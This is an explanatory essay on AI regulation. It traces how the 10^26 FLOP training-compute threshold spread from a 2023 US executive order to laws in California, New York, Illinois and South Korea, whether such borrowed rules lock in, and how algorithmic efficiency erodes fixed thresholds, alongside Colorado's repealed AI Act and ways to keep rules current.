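South Korea, California, New York and Illinois all use a threshold of 10^26 FLOP to decide which AI models face their strictest safety duties. The figure entered law through an American executive order of October 2023. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and all four governments adopted the figure after that. This alone doesn't show that they would find it hard to change.

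### How a rule could get stuck

A government might keep a borrowed rule unchanged after the original changes, for several reasons. Rewriting a law takes parliamentary time and expertise, and a country that copied a text because it had few specialists may still have few when the text needs updating. Companies that have paid to comply may oppose a change that makes them pay again. Regulators build forms, databases and staff training around a definition, and would have to revise them if it changed. Officials also find it comfortable to match other governments. New York uses California's threshold, for example, and anyone in Albany who proposed a different figure would have to defend it, while nobody has to defend the shared one.

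The clearest evidence of lock-in would be governments keeping copied text for years after the original was changed for a reason that also applies to them. A few months of inaction prove little, since parliaments are also slow to update rules they wrote themselves. Researchers would also have to check that rules of the same age that weren't copied aren't equally out of date.

### Where 10^26 came from

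The executive order required companies to tell the government about models trained with more than 10^26 operations and to share the results of their safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10^23. The order contained no explanation for either figure. Both were provisional, since the order required the Secretary of Commerce to define the technical conditions and update them regularly.

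| Date | Rule | Threshold | Situation in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 | Revoked |
| August 2024 | EU AI Act | 10^25 | In force |
| September 2024 | California, SB 1047 | 10^26, and a training cost above $100 million | Vetoed |
| September 2025 | California, SB 53 | 10^26 | In force |
| December 2025 | New York, RAISE Act | 10^26 | Starts in January 2027 |
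| January 2026 | South Korea, decree under the AI Basic Act | 10^26, with two further conditions | In force |
| July 2026 | Illinois, SB 315 | 10^26 | Starts in January 2027 |

In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) inferred the likely reasoning behind each threshold from the models it covered in July 2024. No developer had officially reported training a model with more than 10^26 operations, so the American order was aimed at future models that might have unexpected abilities. The EU's threshold of 10^25 covered the leading models, including, by outside estimates, GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra. The EU Act's recitals explain why the EU counts computation, but not why it chose 10^25.

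In *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* (2024), Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, associated the American figure with training runs costing about $100 million, which very few companies had paid for, and the EU's figure with runs costing about $10 million, which many companies had paid for. He predicted that the EU would have to regulate far more companies than it expected.

Later drafters had little need to justify 10^26. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, scholars, AI companies, and governments around the world had supported compute thresholds. The number's history is therefore better explained by the comfort of matching others than by the difficulty of rewriting a rule, because each of these governments was writing a new rule and could have picked another figure.

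### How far a fixed threshold slips

Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. If the amount needed for a given capability falls by a factor of *r* each year, a fixed threshold slips by this much after *t* years:

slip = *r*^*t*

Suppose the compute needed to reach a given level of capability halves every year. After three years, a developer needs only an eighth as much, so matching a model that once took 10^26 FLOP takes 1.25 × 10^25. The new model is well below a 10^26 threshold, although it can do everything the old one could.

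Actual progress seems to be faster. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combines models' scores on many tests with their training computation and release dates. It estimates that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of about six each year, or about nine for the models that use computation most efficiently. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) estimates a yearly factor of 3.5, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete. An influential 2024 estimate was 2.8.

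| Yearly fall in computation needed | Slip after three years | Computation that now matches an old 10^26 model |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 8 | 1.25 × 10^25 |
| 2.8-fold | 23 | 4.4 × 10^24 |
| 3.5-fold | 43 | 2.3 × 10^24 |
| 6-fold | 216 | 4.6 × 10^23 |
| 9-fold | 729 | 1.4 × 10^23 |

About three years have passed since the executive order. At any of the four estimated rates, a new model that matches an old one trained with 10^26 operations would now fall below both the American and EU thresholds.

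These rates are very uncertain. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of two to six, while *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates from three to 60. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) gives a reason to doubt the bottom rows of the table. It attributes most of the progress between 2017 and 2023 to two innovations that help more when a developer uses more computation. If that is right, a developer far below the threshold would benefit less than the average rate suggests.

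A fixed threshold meant to cover only the few most advanced models will also gradually cover too many, because the computation used for the largest models keeps growing. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, it has grown about fivefold a year, or 125-fold in three years. The 10^26 threshold has lasted quite well by this measure, since it covered no officially reported model in July 2024 and, by outside estimates, a few American ones in early 2026.

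A legislature therefore has to decide what its threshold is for. It has to lower the threshold as training becomes more efficient if it wants to keep covering models with a particular dangerous capability, but raise it if it wants to keep covering only the leading models. Heim and Koessler add that regulators might also raise the threshold if they learn that the models above it are fairly harmless, or if society gets better at defending itself.

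### Computation spent after training

A model can also do more if it gets more computation when people use it, for example to reason for longer or to try a problem many times. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) gives an illustration in which this extra computation lets a model trained with 10^24 FLOP match one trained with 10^26, a factor of 100. Combined with the factor of 8 from the yearly halving example, the training computation needed to match a model at the old threshold would fall by a factor of 8 × 100 = 800, from 10^26 to 1.25 × 10^23 FLOP.

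The factor of 100 is an illustration, not a measurement. Multiplying it by the sixfold yearly rate would also be wrong, because the test scores behind that rate probably already reflect newer models' longer reasoning. In 2024 Heim and Koessler estimated that improvements made after the main training run are equivalent to multiplying training computation by five to 20, and they doubted that such improvements would let a model skip several generations.

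Toby Ord takes the problem more seriously in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025). He accepts that a GPT-4-level model could not make good use of 100,000 times more computation, but notes that developers were quickly getting better at using large amounts. Counting computation at use towards the threshold would be difficult, partly because a developer can't know before release how much its customers will use. Ord suggests a second, lower threshold, such as 10^24 FLOP, for models trained to benefit from extra computation at use. None of the laws in the table of thresholds has such a threshold. The EU comes closest to a remedy, because the Commission can designate a model below 10^25 FLOP if its capabilities are high enough.

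### Colorado's AI Act and its imitators

Colorado's AI Act of 2024 was a template for a different group of bills, which covered high-risk systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a home. It would have required companies to take care to prevent discrimination, run risk management programmes and assess their systems' impact. After its first postponement, Elon Musk's company xAI challenged the act in court. The federal Department of Justice joined the lawsuit, and a court order paused enforcement, according to Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026).

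On 14 May 2026 Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement law without any of those three duties. The new law focuses on transparency and consumer rights, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). From 1 January 2027, companies must tell people when an automated system materially influences an important decision about them. If the decision is unfavourable, they must explain it within 30 days and offer a review by a person. Robert Rodriguez, the state senator who sponsored the original act, told CBS News (2026) that he had perhaps been slightly ahead of his time.

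Most of the bills modelled on the original act had failed or shrunk before then:

- **Virginia:** The legislature passed a bill that largely mirrored Colorado's act, according to Baker McKenzie (2025). It got through the Senate by 21 votes to 19, and the governor vetoed it in March 2025. A 2026 law instead orders a study of independent organisations that could assess AI systems.
- **Texas:** In March 2025 lawmakers introduced a new version of their broad bill with much lighter requirements for private companies, as CIO Dive reported.
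- **Connecticut:** The Senate passed a reduced bill in 2025, which did not become law. In May 2026 the governor signed one with separate rules for uses such as chatbots, synthetic media and automated decisions.
- **New York:** The Senate passed a bill like Colorado's original act, with independent audits added, and sent it to the Assembly in June 2026, weeks after Colorado had abandoned the model.

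*The State of State AI* (Gluck, Do and Rice, 2025) reports that no state enacted a law like Colorado's in 2025. Colorado's retreat can't explain the failures in Virginia and Texas, because both came months before Colorado first postponed its act in the summer of 2025. The states more likely reacted to the same pressures, including industry opposition and a new federal government hostile to AI regulation.

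Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) connects Colorado's decision with wider worries about overregulation and mentions the EU's agreement to delay its own rules for high-risk AI. But EU negotiators reached that agreement only in May 2026, too late to have prompted the committee that recommended Colorado's changes.

Colorado's AI act never took effect, but other states now use its concepts. Gluck and colleagues found that the act's focus on "high-risk" systems and "consequential decisions" influenced laws in Utah, Montana, Arkansas, Kentucky and Texas. This is a mild form of lock-in, and not necessarily a harmful one, since a shared definition can support either strong or weak duties.

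The Colorado case also shows when lock-in is unlikely. The state could replace its act fairly easily because no company had yet had to comply and no court had interpreted it. According to Arnold & Porter (2026), the Federal Trade Commission has proposed a policy statement suggesting that federal law may override even the reduced law that replaced it.

### After the EU changed its Act

The EU's amendments to the Act took effect on 27 July 2026. Norway and the candidates for EU membership will have to follow them, but as of December 2026, no country that chose to borrow from the Act is known to have changed its law in response.

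Kazakhstan's June amendments came before the EU signed its own changes. Kazakhstan's law has no separate ban on AI-made intimate images like the EU's new one, but it bans AI output that other laws prohibit, and that ban may already cover such images.

A copied rule that is out of date can be stricter than the current version of the original. Vietnam has not changed its deadlines for high-risk uses of AI, but they now come before the EU's because the EU postponed its matching deadlines. If Vietnam keeps its dates and can enforce them, people there will get some protection sooner than Europeans.

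South Korea has left itself room to follow the EU's delay, because officials can extend their existing pause on most fines.

Four months is too short to tell whether any of these countries is stuck with outdated rules. The frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois should soon provide a better test, because their definitions started out almost identical. In November 2026, California's governor announced next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight (*Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). If California changes its definitions and the other two states keep the old ones for years, that would be stronger evidence of lock-in than any we have now.

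### Ways to keep a rule current

A review clause in California's SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend every year whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and its developer. The department must aim for simple definitions that outsiders can verify and developers can apply before they start training. The first report is due by 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, so the clause is untested.

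The legislature can ignore these reports, whereas earlier texts would have let officials make changes themselves. SB 1047 would have required a state agency to update the bill's definition by regulation each year, and an early version of SB 53 would have let the attorney general adjust who was covered. According to a California State Assembly analysis, lawmakers replaced the attorney general's power with the annual report.

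The clause also favours one of the two purposes of a threshold. It calls for a definition that covers models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development", which suggests raising the threshold as the largest models grow. The law could then stop covering a model as dangerous as those that worried legislators in 2025, because larger models had appeared.

The EU's AI Act lets the Commission amend the 10^25 FLOP threshold and requires it to do so when necessary to keep up with technology, but the Commission had not done so by December 2026. Heim and Koessler criticise the Act's instructions for doing this. The instructions mention both better algorithms and more efficient hardware, but more efficient hardware only lets more companies afford to train a model with 10^25 FLOP, without making that model any more dangerous. The instructions also leave out what regulators learn about the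 risks.

An agency that can update a rule quickly can also weaken it with little public attention. The European Parliament and the Council can block a change by the Commission, but the change doesn't need their approval to take effect. South Korea's science ministry has already used a decree and guidelines to narrow the range of systems that count as high-impact.

Colorado's attorney general is now writing rules on when a system "materially influences" a decision. Yam News' *科羅拉多州新AI監管法徵意見* (2026), a Taiwanese report, describes a choice between a low threshold and a high one, which would exempt more systems. In October 2026 the US Chamber of Commerce asked for a narrower rule and at least 12 months to comply after the final text appears (Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*). The public consultation included a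 hearing but was much less visible than a vote to repeal the law.

A legislature can also refer to outside technical standards, which experts can revise without a new law. The EU does this for high-risk AI systems, but the European Parliament's research service reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The delay helped force the EU to amend the AI Act itself. For general-purpose models, the Commission had not requested standards by October 2026. Relying on outside standards also gives private bodies, in which companies take part, much of the say over what the law requires.

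Expiry dates are rarer. Colorado's new law gives companies 60 days to correct most violations before they face a penalty, but this provision expires on 1 January 2030. The law will then become stricter without another vote, unless legislators extend the provision. They may well do so, since Colorado has already moved the starting date of its AI rules twice. An expiry date on a safety duty would force legislators to reconsider an outdated rule, but it would be riskier because opponents could get rid of a good rule just by blocking its renewal.

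### The case for leaving common rules alone

Frequent rule changes also cost companies money. On 1 January 2027, companies will face new rules on automated decisions in both Colorado and California, with "vastly different thresholds" for who is covered, according to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026). Engine, which speaks for start-ups, considers inconsistency between states a bigger problem than any single rule. A small company may have to pay lawyers to compare a dozen definitions instead of spending the money on testing its product.

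Common rules also help the authorities. If New York and Illinois define an incident the same way, they can compare reports, and a court decision in one state can guide judges in the other. The GW Regulatory Studies Center argues that shared scope, definitions and core duties make the three frontier laws a coherent system. A state that kept changing its definitions would lose part of this benefit. Developers also plan large training runs months ahead and need to know which duties will apply.

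These are good reasons to keep definitions and reporting forms stable, but weaker reasons to keep an old threshold. A company can keep the same reporting system when the threshold changes, and several states can change it together. Heim and Koessler describe a threshold that would adjust automatically, for example by staying at a tenth of the computation used for the largest existing model. States that adopted the same formula would keep matching thresholds without new votes. But older models would fall below the threshold as larger ones appeared, so regulators would need another way to cover any that were still dangerous.
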